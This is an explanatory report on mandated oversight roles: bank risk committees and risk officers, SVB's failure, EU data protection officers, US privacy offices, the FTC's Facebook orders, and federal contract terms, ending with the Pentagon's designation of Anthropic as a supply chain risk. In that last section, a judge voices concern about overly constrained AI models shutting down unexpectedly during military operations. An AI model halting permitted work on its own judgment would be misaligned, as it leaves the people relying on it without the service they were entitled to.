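Balasubramanyan and colleagues used the Dodd-Frank requirements to get around this problem. Their sample was 94 listed banks that had at least $3 billion in assets at some point between 2005 and 2015. Of these, 52 were above $10 billion both when the Act passed and when the Fed checked their size in 2014. Fourteen of the 52 had no qualifying committee in 2010 and had to add one, while the other 38 already had one and served as the comparison group. Only four banks had to appoint a chief risk officer, and 19 already had one.

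The method compares the change in risk at the 14 banks that added a committee with the change at the 38 comparison banks. Share prices at the 14 could have become less volatile because the crisis had ended or because other parts of Dodd-Frank, such as stress tests, made banks safer, but these things should also have affected the 38. Only a larger fall in risk at the 14 than at the 38 would be evidence that the committees reduced it.

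Balasubramanyan and colleagues found that risk did not fall more at banks that had no risk committee before the Dodd-Frank Act than at banks that already had one. The volatility of daily share returns, their main measure of risk, dropped sharply in both groups after the Act and, if anything, dropped more at the banks that already had a committee. The results for tail risk were similar. The committee's apparent effect on a commercial estimate of each bank's chance of default was less consistent, and depended on how they defined a committee and which years they included.

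More strangely, volatility at the four banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer rose relative to the comparison group, by about 23 percent of the typical bank's level. I would not conclude that appointing a risk officer makes a bank riskier, because the effect disappeared without the 2008 and 2009 data and was not clear in default estimates or derivatives trading. Risk had also risen more during the crisis at the banks that already had these structures, so it had further to fall afterwards, which would make the other banks look worse by comparison.

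A second test, limited to banks between $3 billion and $17 billion, compared those just above the $10 billion threshold with smaller ones that had not set up a committee. It found no significant difference in risk. The researchers could not run this test for risk officers because only three usable banks were close enough to the $50 billion threshold. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024), the journal version, also reports no evidence that risk committees or risk officers affect risk.

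### Why the two studies differ

Both studies could be right. *Why do bank boards have risk committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2021) points out that many large and complex banks had set up risk committees before the law required them. Fifth Third, a bank in Cincinnati, formed its committee in 2002, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* Managers who set up a committee voluntarily presumably expect to use it. A mandate adds committees only at banks whose managers had decided against one, perhaps because they didn't want the interference or because their business was simple and had little need of one. *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Drexel University's LeBow College of Business, 2023) suggests that the banks that benefit from these structures may already have had them before Dodd-Frank.

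The studies also measured different things. Ellul and Yerramilli scored how strong a risk function was, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues mostly recorded whether it existed. The latter could not tell from public filings whether committee members understood risk management, or whether the risk officer reported in practice to both the committee and the chief executive. They mention that a bank could meet the requirement by appointing someone whom the traders ignored, but wonder how likely this is when supervisors visit so often.

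Another explanation is that a committee can work well without making banks safer on average. It may show one bank that it is taking too much risk and another that it can safely take more. Stulz and colleagues argue that committees can be valuable even if nobody expects them to reduce risk, and they too found that setting one up did not reduce risk on average.

There is also some evidence that risk officers can encourage risk-taking. Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found in 2017 that banks that hired a chief risk officer between 1995 and 2010 then increased their use of risky derivatives. They attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take chances. But most of these banks hired the officer voluntarily, so they may already have been planning to expand their trading.

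### Failures too rare to count

Congress wanted to prevent another financial crisis, but neither study provides much evidence on whether risk committees help with that. The mandate study follows banks after they complied only up to 2015, and there was no banking crisis in that period. The researchers also dropped banks that were acquired or that failed, even though failure is the outcome that matters most.

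Even a complete sample would be too small to show whether risk committees prevent bank failures. Suppose each of the 14 banks had a 1 percent chance of failing in any year, and a risk committee halved that chance. Over five years, the expected number of failures would fall from 0.7 to 0.35. The most likely number would be zero in both cases, so a researcher would probably see no difference.

Share prices provide far more data than failures do, but they reflect only the dangers investors have noticed. Ellul and Yerramilli's study covers a real crisis, so it is more relevant to disasters, but the safer banks may simply have been more cautious.

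### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology companies and held their deposits, most of which exceeded the limit for deposit insurance. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021, and it put much of the money into securities that lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it was selling securities and planned to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

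Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had a risk committee throughout 2022 but no chief risk officer for much of the year. The chief risk officer stepped down on 29 April, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023), and her successor started in December, according to Insurance Journal (2023). In between, a committee of senior risk staff, many of them new, ran risk management.

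The bank's trouble began before the vacancy. The bank had a limit on how much of its value it could lose if interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of its 2023 review of the failure, reports that the bank was over this limit for most of the time from September 2020 to October 2022. Managers responded by changing the model's assumptions, which made the risk look smaller. The Fed found no evidence that they had told the full board about these breaches. They also began removing the bank's protection against rising rates in March 2022, while the risk officer was still in her job, and finished in July, after she had left it.

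In April 2020 supervisors wrote that the bank's risk function lacked authority, tools and resources, but they still rated the bank's management satisfactory, partly because profits were good. A more experienced supervisory team took over in 2021 as the bank outgrew its supervisory category. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and California's regulator sent the board their findings on 31 May 2022, in a letter that became public after the bank failed. They found that the risk committee had not held private sessions with the chief risk officer and relied heavily on the chief executive to assess her performance. The chief executive therefore largely shaped what the committee heard about risk. Internal audit had not covered the risk function in its 2020 or 2021 plans.

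The letter gave the bank until 31 August to produce plans for fixing these problems. Supervisors had also concluded that the risk officer lacked the experience for such a large bank, and the chief executive had said in February that he intended to replace her. Supervisors could have cited the bank for not having a risk officer, as the rule required, but decided not to because it was looking for one. It was reasonable to worry that a citation might hurry the bank into a poor appointment just to comply, but the decision left a legal requirement unenforced for at least seven months.

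In August 2022 supervisors downgraded the bank's governance to "deficient", although they still did not think its safety was under threat. They had considered a full examination of its interest rate risk that year, but postponed it to the third quarter of 2023 to concentrate on governance and liquidity. By then the bank no longer existed. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) complained that supervision had come to resemble "examination-as-management consulting" and had neglected basic financial risks. The postponement supports this criticism, but examiners had seen the breached limits in 2020, 2021 and 2022 without pressing the bank to act, so another examination might not have changed much.

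The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from the 2023 review blamed the bank's directors and managers first. It also concluded that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and been too slow to make it fix the ones they found. Finally, it blamed the Fed's decision, after the 2018 law, to relax requirements for banks of this size and supervise them less assertively. That criticism concerned matters such as capital and liquidity. The 2018 law had kept the requirement for a risk committee and a chief risk officer at banks as large as this one, as the Virginia Bankers Association pointed out.

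A newer review disputes part of this account. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, had long called for an independent inquiry, and the Fed hired an outside firm, Starling, to conduct it. Starling's first findings, which Bowman announced in September 2026, were that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's vulnerabilities by March 2022, and that the 2018 law was not the reason supervision failed (EconoTimes, *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*, 2026). *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) reports that these findings reassess three earlier government reviews. A second set of findings was that staff took substantial action, but that it did not fix the problems because the Fed's board in Washington and its regional banks shared responsibility without a clear division of authority.

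## Data protection officers in Europe and privacy offices in the United States

Since May 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required many organisations to appoint a data protection officer and has forbidden them to dismiss the officer for doing the job. American bank rules require large banks to have a chief risk officer, a similar role, but don't stop them from replacing that person.

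No general federal law in the United States requires companies to have a privacy officer, but many large companies appointed one. They did so while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, was bringing privacy cases under a statute that bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices without defining either word.

### What the European officer does

Articles 37 to 39 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) set the rules for data protection officers. Public bodies other than courts must appoint one. A company must do so if its core activities involve regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale, or large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health or criminal records. This covers a social network that tracks its users for advertisers, but probably not a factory that only keeps payroll records. The officer can be an employee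 or an outside contractor, and a group of companies can share one.

The officer advises the company on data protection law, monitors whether it complies, and deals with the national data protection authority. On request, the officer advises on impact assessments, which are studies of the risks a project poses to the people whose data it uses. Unlike a drug maker's quality unit, the officer has no veto, so the company can launch a product over the officer's objections.

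A company must involve its data protection officer early in every data protection issue, provide the necessary resources, and give no instructions about how to do the job. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management, and the company may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. An authority can fine a company that breaks the rules on officers up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Actual fines can be much smaller. In 2019 Hamburg's authority fined Facebook's German subsidiary €51,000 for not telling it who the officer was.

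EU countries can require more companies to have a data protection officer than the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does. Germany required one at companies with at least ten people regularly working on automated data processing, then raised the threshold to 20 in November 2019. Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, considered a bill to replace the officer with a senior manager responsible for data, but it lapsed before the 2024 election.

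### Dismissal and conflicts of interest

An employer that wants to get rid of an awkward data protection officer is unlikely to give that as the reason. In *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a dismissal for a more ordinary reason. LH was head of legal affairs and data protection officer at Leistritz, a German company. In July 2018, less than six months after she became data protection officer, Leistritz gave her notice because it was outsourcing both her legal and her data protection work.

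The GDPR protects officers only from dismissal for performing their tasks, so it might not have helped her. German law was stricter, and a company that had to have an officer could end that person's employment only for a reason serious enough to justify dismissal without notice. The lower German courts decided that a reorganisation was not serious enough. Leistritz appealed, and Germany's Federal Labour Court asked the CJEU whether a country could give officers more protection from dismissal than the GDPR does.

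The CJEU said German law could give officers extra protection, provided this didn't defeat the regulation's own aims. An employer must still be able to remove an officer who is no longer qualified or doesn't do the job properly. The German court then applied the ruling and upheld the German protection, according to Niemann and Wypych, two lawyers who advise employers. Under the German rule, the officer doesn't have to prove the company's real reason for removing her. Some German legal scholars object that the rule puts economic pressure on companies to keep an officer for a long time.

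The CJEU's *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023) concerned a data protection officer who also chaired his company's works council, the elected body that represents employees. FC had worked for X-FAB since 1993 and became data protection officer for it and several related companies in 2015. The companies removed him from that post in December 2017 at the request of the data protection authority of Thuringia, a German state. As a precaution, they dismissed him from it again on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. X-FAB argued that nobody could properly hold both positions.

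The CJEU held that a data protection officer may have other duties, but not ones that involve deciding the "objectives and methods" of processing personal data, because the officer has to review those decisions independently. A head of marketing who chooses which customer data to collect, for example, could not also be the officer. National courts must assess conflicts case by case, looking at how the company is organised. The CJEU added that a national law would undermine the GDPR if it prevented a company from dismissing an officer who had a conflict of interest. In June 2023 the Federal Labour Court ruled for X-FAB because chairing a works council is usually incompatible with being the data protection officer.

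### What officers' working lives look like

Twenty-five data protection authorities investigated in 2023 how organisations were treating their officers. The European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, published the results in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). The authorities sent a questionnaire to 61,962 organisations and officers and received 17,490 replies, or 28 percent. Most of the figures below are medians of the national results, so a country with a few replies counts as much as one with 10,000.

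Only 46 percent of officers worked full time in the role, and 34 percent served more than one organisation. Officers advised on the law at 97 percent of organisations but monitored impact assessments at only 70 percent. On average, about a fifth of respondents said the officer took part in decisions about how to process data, a role close to what the CJEU had just ruled out in *X-FAB*.

Access to top management was also weaker than the GDPR intends. Respondents most often said the officer reported to top management once or twice a year. In four countries, at least 30 percent of respondents said the officer wasn't expected to report to top management at all. Some organisation charts showed only a dotted line between the officer and senior management.

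Few respondents reported that an officer had been dismissed or penalised for doing the job, with national figures ranging from zero to 4.35 percent. But organisations supplied 86 percent of the replies, and an employer has little reason to tell a regulator that it punished its officer. An officer who never objects is also unlikely to be punished. Only 12 organisations admitted having no officer when the law required one, a number the EDPB considered implausibly low.

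Ten authorities in the survey were broadly satisfied with what they found, while four judged awareness and compliance to be low. In several countries, respondents said that organisations generally followed their officer's advice. The survey did not test whether organisations with stronger officers misused less data. It also collected no information on an organisation's size or what data it used, so it can't show how officers fare in technology companies.

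Authorities have enforced the rules on data protection officers unevenly. Belgium's authority adopted eight decisions about officers between April 2020 and August 2023, on matters such as conflicts of interest and failure to report to top management. The Dutch authority mostly treated an officer's poor position within the organization as something that made another violation worse.

### Why American companies appointed privacy officers

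In a 1994 study of seven American companies, Jeff Smith found that managers gave privacy little thought when they developed technology or new lines of business. Smith blamed the vagueness of American law and recommended stronger, European-style regulation. Congress didn't adopt it, but over the next 15 years companies hired chief privacy officers, trained staff and paid for privacy audits.

The Berkeley professors Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan wanted to know why, so for *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011) they interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field had named as leaders. According to Mondaq's *Minding the Gap*, the officers came from nine companies in a range of industries.

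These officers regarded the law as a minimum and talked about earning customers' trust. They credited much of their influence to the FTC, which had begun bringing privacy cases in the late 1990s, at first mainly against companies that broke their own published promises and later against a wider range of conduct. Some owed their jobs to an FTC case against their employer. Executives couldn't be sure what the agency would consider unfair next, so they needed someone who followed its cases and speeches and could guess. State laws that made companies tell customers about data breaches also strengthened the officers' influence, since a breach now meant bad publicity.

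Personnel managers gained influence in a similar way, by interpreting Title VII. Bamberger and Mulligan (2013), in *Privacy in Europe*, borrow Edelman's term "managerialization" but are more hopeful about it than she was. If privacy becomes part of how a company manages risk, it may influence decisions that a consent form never would.

Bamberger and Mulligan later extended their research to Germany, France, Spain and Britain, conducting almost 100 interviews in all. *The Modern Privacy Function* reports that privacy officers had the most power in Germany and the United States. A summary of their 2015 book, *Privacy on the Ground*, attributes this to ambiguous regulation in those two countries. Companies in France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, tended to concentrate on compliance procedures.

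German law had required many companies to have a data protection officer since the 1970s, which makes it hard to conclude that voluntary officers are better than compulsory ones. German and American law both seem to have left officers some decisions to make, which may explain the difference between countries. But with only a few countries to compare, the difference could also come from business culture or the particular companies that agreed to take part.

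### What engineers remembered

Ari Waldman, a law professor, asked whether the privacy officers' ideas reached the people who build products. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Waldman interviewed nearly 80 engineers, programmers and designers over 16 months in 2016 and 2017, and reported on those who had worked for high-technology companies. Waldman also interviewed 14 lawyers at private firms.

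Many of the engineers thought of privacy either as telling users what would happen to their data or as keeping hackers out. An engineer with the second view could encrypt a user's location history without asking whether the app needed to collect it. Eleven interviewees remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined the company, in one case during a five-minute talk. Many had never seen the checklists and impact assessments that privacy officers had described to Bamberger and Mulligan. When a privacy question came up during design, the engineers usually settled it themselves.

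Google created a privacy team in 2010, after several privacy failures, that was supposed to place staff alongside product designers. Former employees told Waldman that in practice the team often reviewed products at the end of development, concentrated on security, and didn't want to get in the way. One recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead".

The outside lawyers mostly saw their job as protecting clients from the FTC and state attorneys general. One said she wrote privacy policies for the FTC because nobody else read them. Such a policy can easily be a symbolic structure. Waldman later applied Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity to privacy law in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020).

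### Why the studies disagree

| | Bamberger and Mulligan | Waldman |
|---|---|---|
| Main interviewees | Chief privacy officers | Engineers, programmers and designers |
| How they were found | Named by peers as leaders | Personal referrals, conferences and a professional network |
| Companies | Leading companies in several industries | Technology companies, from start-ups to Google and Facebook |
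| Main subject | What privacy officers do and why | What designers think privacy is and how they handle it |

Both accounts could be accurate. Bamberger and Mulligan chose officers for their good reputations, and these officers probably worked at companies that took privacy more seriously than most. Senior officers can describe the policy they wrote but may not know whether an engineer three levels below them has read it. They also have a reason to present their work favourably.

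Waldman's method, by contrast, may understate the influence of privacy offices. An engineer may not know that the privacy office killed a project before it reached the design team, and a former employee may judge an old employer harshly. About a third of the interviewees were referred by other interviewees, and people recruited this way tend to resemble one another. Waldman warns that the results don't represent all engineers, and presents them as a sign that the officers' vision hadn't yet spread through their companies, rather than as a refutation.

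The difference in job titles doesn't explain everything, since Bamberger and Mulligan said in an interview with the privacy scholar Daniel Solove that they had also spoken to engineers and others at the officers' companies. Neither study tried a better test, which would be to list the changes one company's privacy office asked for over a year and check which of them appeared in the finished products.

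Waldman found that companies were better at building privacy into design if they had faced strong regulatory intervention. Google fits this finding poorly. It had been under an FTC order since 2011, but its former employees still described a box-checking process.

More recently, companies have begun to hire engineers to work on privacy full time, which might narrow the gap Waldman found. Samarin, Narla and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 of these engineers in the United States and found that their duties, skills and place in the organisation varied widely. Some organisations are cutting back their traditional privacy teams, according to *The Chief Privacy Officer's New Priorities*, by the executive search firm Spencer Stuart. An American company can usually do that legally, unless it has promised a regulator not to.

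### The 2019 order against Facebook

Facebook has twice agreed to run a privacy programme, first under a 2012 FTC order that also required an outsider to assess the programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC assessed it for February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that the controls were working effectively. During that period, Facebook learned that a researcher had passed data on millions of its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

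In July 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order by misleading users about their control over their data. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order, which took effect in April 2020 and lasts 20 years. The new order regulates the company's internal organisation much more than the 2012 order did.

Facebook had to create a privacy committee of independent directors, similar in structure to the safety committee OpenAI later set up. An independent nominating committee chooses the members, and removing them takes a supermajority vote, so Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the shareholder votes, can't remove them alone. The privacy committee approves the compliance officers who run the privacy programme, and only it can remove them. This protects the officers from Zuckerberg more directly than the GDPR protects a data protection officer, who has to rely on a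 court after being dismissed.

The order also requires staff to review the privacy risks of each new or changed product before launch and record the result. Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify every quarter that the programme complies with the order, and a false certification can bring personal penalties. An outside assessor approved by the FTC examines the programme every two years and can't rely mainly on what managers say.

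Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it left Facebook's advertising business untouched, so the company could still decide how much data to collect as long as it documented the decision.

In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta, formerly Facebook, had not fully complied with the new order. The outside assessor had found gaps and weaknesses across the privacy programme, which the agency considered a substantial risk to the public. The FTC also alleged that Meta had misled parents about whom their children could talk to on Messenger Kids, and had given some app developers access to data after saying it would cut them off. Some of this conduct happened before the order took effect, so the committee couldn't have prevented it.

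The assessor's report suggests that the outside check had improved since 2017. It reflects less well on the internal structure, since the programme still had these weaknesses with the committee, the compliance officers and the quarterly certifications all in place. The committee's minutes are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether its members knew about the problems and pressed managers to fix them.

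The FTC's main proposals in 2023 relied less on Meta's judgment. They would have banned the company from making money from the data of users under 18, and stopped it from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme complied. Meta called the move a political stunt and sued, arguing that the agency had no power to rewrite the settlement by itself. Federal courts declined to halt the FTC's proceeding while that dispute continued.

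In May 2025 the broadcaster NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its product risk reviews, including privacy reviews. A product team would usually fill in a questionnaire and get an instant decision from an AI system. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complex issues. If the system decides which products are low-risk from the product team's own answers, the privacy staff may never see the cases the team has misjudged.

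## Government purchasing and the contractor's ethics and safety staff

The FTC could reorganise Facebook's privacy work only after accusing the company of breaking the law. A government buyer can make similar demands without accusing anyone, because a company that wants the contract has to accept its terms. The American government spends more than $700 billion a year on contracts, so those terms reach a large part of the economy.

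### How a buyer reorganises a seller

Suppose an engineering company with 300 employees wants to supply parts to the navy. It must meet eligibility rules to bid, and it may first need a security clearance or a certificate. If it wins, its contract will include dozens of standard clauses, most of which it can't negotiate. It must copy many of them into its subcontracts, so they also bind suppliers that the navy never deals with. A senior manager certifies that the company complies, and government auditors can check.

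Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly deceives the government to get paid, for example by submitting a false certificate, owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. An employee who knows about the deception can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Managers therefore have good reason to listen when a compliance officer says a certificate is wrong.

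The most serious threat is debarment, which bars a company from new contracts across the federal government, usually for up to three years. Under federal purchasing rules, officials may debar a company only to protect the government, not to punish it, and must give the company notice and a chance to respond. They can agree not to debar a company that replaces the managers responsible or sets up a proper compliance programme.

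### Affirmative action plans

In 1965 President Johnson signed Executive Order 11246, which forbade federal contractors to discriminate and told them to take "affirmative action". Labor Department rules later required companies with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 or more to write a plan for each workplace. The plan compared the share of women and minorities in each group of jobs with their share of the qualified people available. Companies had to set goals where they fell short, and the official in charge had to have top management's support. The department reviewed a small share of contractors each year and very rarely debarred one.

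In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017), the economist Conrad Miller followed workplaces from 1978 to 2004 as they came under the order and as they left it, using the same yearly government reports as Kalev and colleagues' study of diversity programmes. Five years after a workplace first came under the order, the order had raised the Black share of its employees by an average of 0.8 percentage points, or four people in a workplace of 500. The share kept rising at a similar pace after the employer stopped being a contractor.

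Miller argues that this happened partly because the order led employers to screen applicants better. An employer under pressure to hire more Black workers benefits from learning which applicants will do the job well, for example by replacing a manager's impression with a test. Once the employer has paid for the test, it has little reason to stop using it. If Miller is right, even a temporary contract term can change a company permanently, provided the new method is also good for business.

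Other explanations are possible. A company that loses one contract may keep its plan because it hopes to win another, and new employees may recommend the company to their friends. The result also seems to conflict with that of Kalev and colleagues, who found that merely holding a contract didn't make managers more diverse, but Miller counted employees in all jobs, not just managers.

President Trump revoked the order on 21 January 2025. Since no contractor now expects to need an affirmative action plan, hiring over the next few years could be a better test of whether the gains last. But at the same time, Trump complicated that test by requiring contractors to certify that they run no diversity programmes that violate discrimination law. A false certificate can lead to a suit under the False Claims Act, so a company that isn't sure which programmes are illegal may close some legal ones to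 be safe. This gives companies a reason to cut back the equal-opportunity offices that the government had used its contracts to encourage for 60 years.

### Ethics offices in the defence industry

In 1985 the Pentagon's inspector general told Congress that 45 of the 100 largest defence contractors were under investigation. One of the best-known offenders, General Dynamics, had charged the government for boarding an executive's dog. That May the Navy froze new contracts with two of the company's divisions. To lift the freeze, the Navy required, among other things, a strict code of ethics with penalties for employees who broke it. General Dynamics soon set up an ethics office and hotlines.

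A presidential commission led by David Packard, a founder of Hewlett-Packard, recommended in 1986 that contractors do more to police themselves. Large contractors responded with the Defense Industry Initiative on Business Ethics and Conduct, in which they promised to write codes of ethics, train their staff, protect employees who reported wrongdoing and tell the government about violations. No law required these commitments, but the companies had good reason to expect one if they did nothing.

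Two years later the FBI revealed Operation Ill Wind, an investigation into bribery and leaked bidding information in military purchasing. Prosecutors charged more than 60 contractors, consultants and officials. Some of the misconduct was older than the initiative, so the scandal isn't a fair test of it. Companies had also promised to report their own fraud, but few contractors came forward, so in 2007 the Justice Department asked for a rule requiring them to do so.

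The resulting clause, *Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct*, dates from December 2007, and the government strengthened it a year later. It applies to contracts worth more than a few million dollars that last at least 120 days. The contractor must have a written code of ethics and must promptly tell the agency's inspector general if it has credible evidence of fraud, bribery or certain other crimes connected with the contract. Larger contractors must also have internal controls and a compliance programme much like the one the sentencing guidelines describe.

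Under the guidelines, a company gets credit for its compliance programme only after a conviction, but a contractor needs a programme soon after it wins the contract. Officials can also debar a company if one of its senior managers knowingly fails to report credible evidence of these crimes.

The 2008 change helps an ethics officer who discovers that a division has been overcharging the army. The officer could already argue that reporting it might earn the company some leniency, and can now add that the company could lose all its federal business if it keeps quiet.

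The clause would do less for an AI developer's safety staff. Companies that sell commercial products don't have to set up the full control system, although they still need a code and must report crimes. Developers often sell the government much the same models they sell everyone else, so they would often qualify for this exemption. And because the clause is about fraud and corruption, a developer that discovered a dangerous ability in its model would have nothing to report under it.

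### Cybersecurity certification

The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification is an example of how a buyer can respond when it stops trusting companies' own assessments. Contractors that handle sensitive military information have had to meet 110 security requirements since the end of 2017, but for years they mostly assessed their own compliance. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors were not consistently doing what they had promised.

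A company's own assessment can be very wrong. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, gave itself a score of 104 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. It didn't correct the figure until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle a False Claims Act case.

The certification scheme has three levels. At the first, companies with the least sensitive information still assess themselves against 15 basic requirements. At the second, which covers the 110 requirements, many companies need a certificate from an approved outside assessor. Government assessors check the few companies at the third level, which adds 24 requirements. A senior official at each company must confirm every year that the company still complies. The department began putting the scheme into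 contracts on 10 November 2025, and its rule set 10 November 2026 as the date for outside certificates to become a standard condition of second-level contracts.

A security manager at a company like MORSECORP now has a much stronger argument for a bigger budget, because the company can't win the contract without the certificate. But the company chooses and pays its assessor, which may encourage assessors to be lenient. The cost also falls more heavily on small companies, since the department estimated that a second-level certificate would cost a small company about $105,000 every three years and a larger one only slightly more. It is too early to know whether the scheme has made military information harder to steal.

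### What civilian agencies ask of AI vendors

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued two memoranda on AI, one on how agencies use it and one on how they buy it. Neither applies to national security systems. Agencies must test any AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety before using it, and must keep monitoring it afterwards. To do this, they need enough information from vendors. Their contracts must bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission, and should make it easy to change vendors.

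A third memorandum, in December 2025, followed an order by President Trump against what he called "woke AI". It covers large language models, the kind of AI used in chatbots. A vendor must give the agency its acceptable use policy, documentation about the model, guidance for users and a way to complain about outputs. Its model must also comply with two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms, the vendor may have to pay for removing the model.

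None of the three memoranda requires a vendor to have a safety team, a risk officer or a hotline for its researchers. Agencies ask about the product and its paperwork. A good safety team makes that paperwork easier to produce, which gives a developer a small reason to keep the team.

In 2026 the government began to write contract terms about the limits developers set on the use of their models. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all his department's contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use". In March the General Services Administration, which runs purchasing for much of the civilian government, proposed a similar term for its AI contracts.

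### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic was already supplying its Claude models to the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's military use policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the department was using Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

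At first the limits didn't seem to worry the department. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told Anthropic to remove all the limits. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military contracts, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Formal notices followed, dated 3 March. This was the first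 time the government had applied such a designation to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

Hegseth held that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the armed forces fight, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic had expected the department to call it in real time for permission for an exception to a limit. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the department that the company had no objection. The America First Policy Institute argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty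 if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system.

Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be disastrous. It also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its values, so the dispute was about values as well as engineering.

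OpenAI reached an agreement with the department just as Anthropic's talks collapsed. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said it would keep control of its technical safeguards and involve its own security-cleared staff. It also said the contract's references to existing law and policy ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

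### Two designations, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The first law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, defines the risk similarly but covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person".

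On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on the first law. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the law. The government no longer argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company. Lin pointed out that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, to say they were "very close" to a deal.

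Lin also blocked the ban on use by other agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government's lawyers had already conceded to the court that military contractors could still use Claude for their other work, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Lin's ruling left the department free to end its Anthropic contracts lawfully and choose another supplier.

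The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the second law on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had acted reasonably and had not retaliated against Anthropic for its views. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). He had similarly said at the May hearing that the model was "still unpredictable" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

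Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Unlike a saboteur, who hides what they are doing, Anthropic had put its limits in the contract.

The second designation therefore stands, while Lin's ruling against the first was still in effect when the appeals court ruled. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed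 rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

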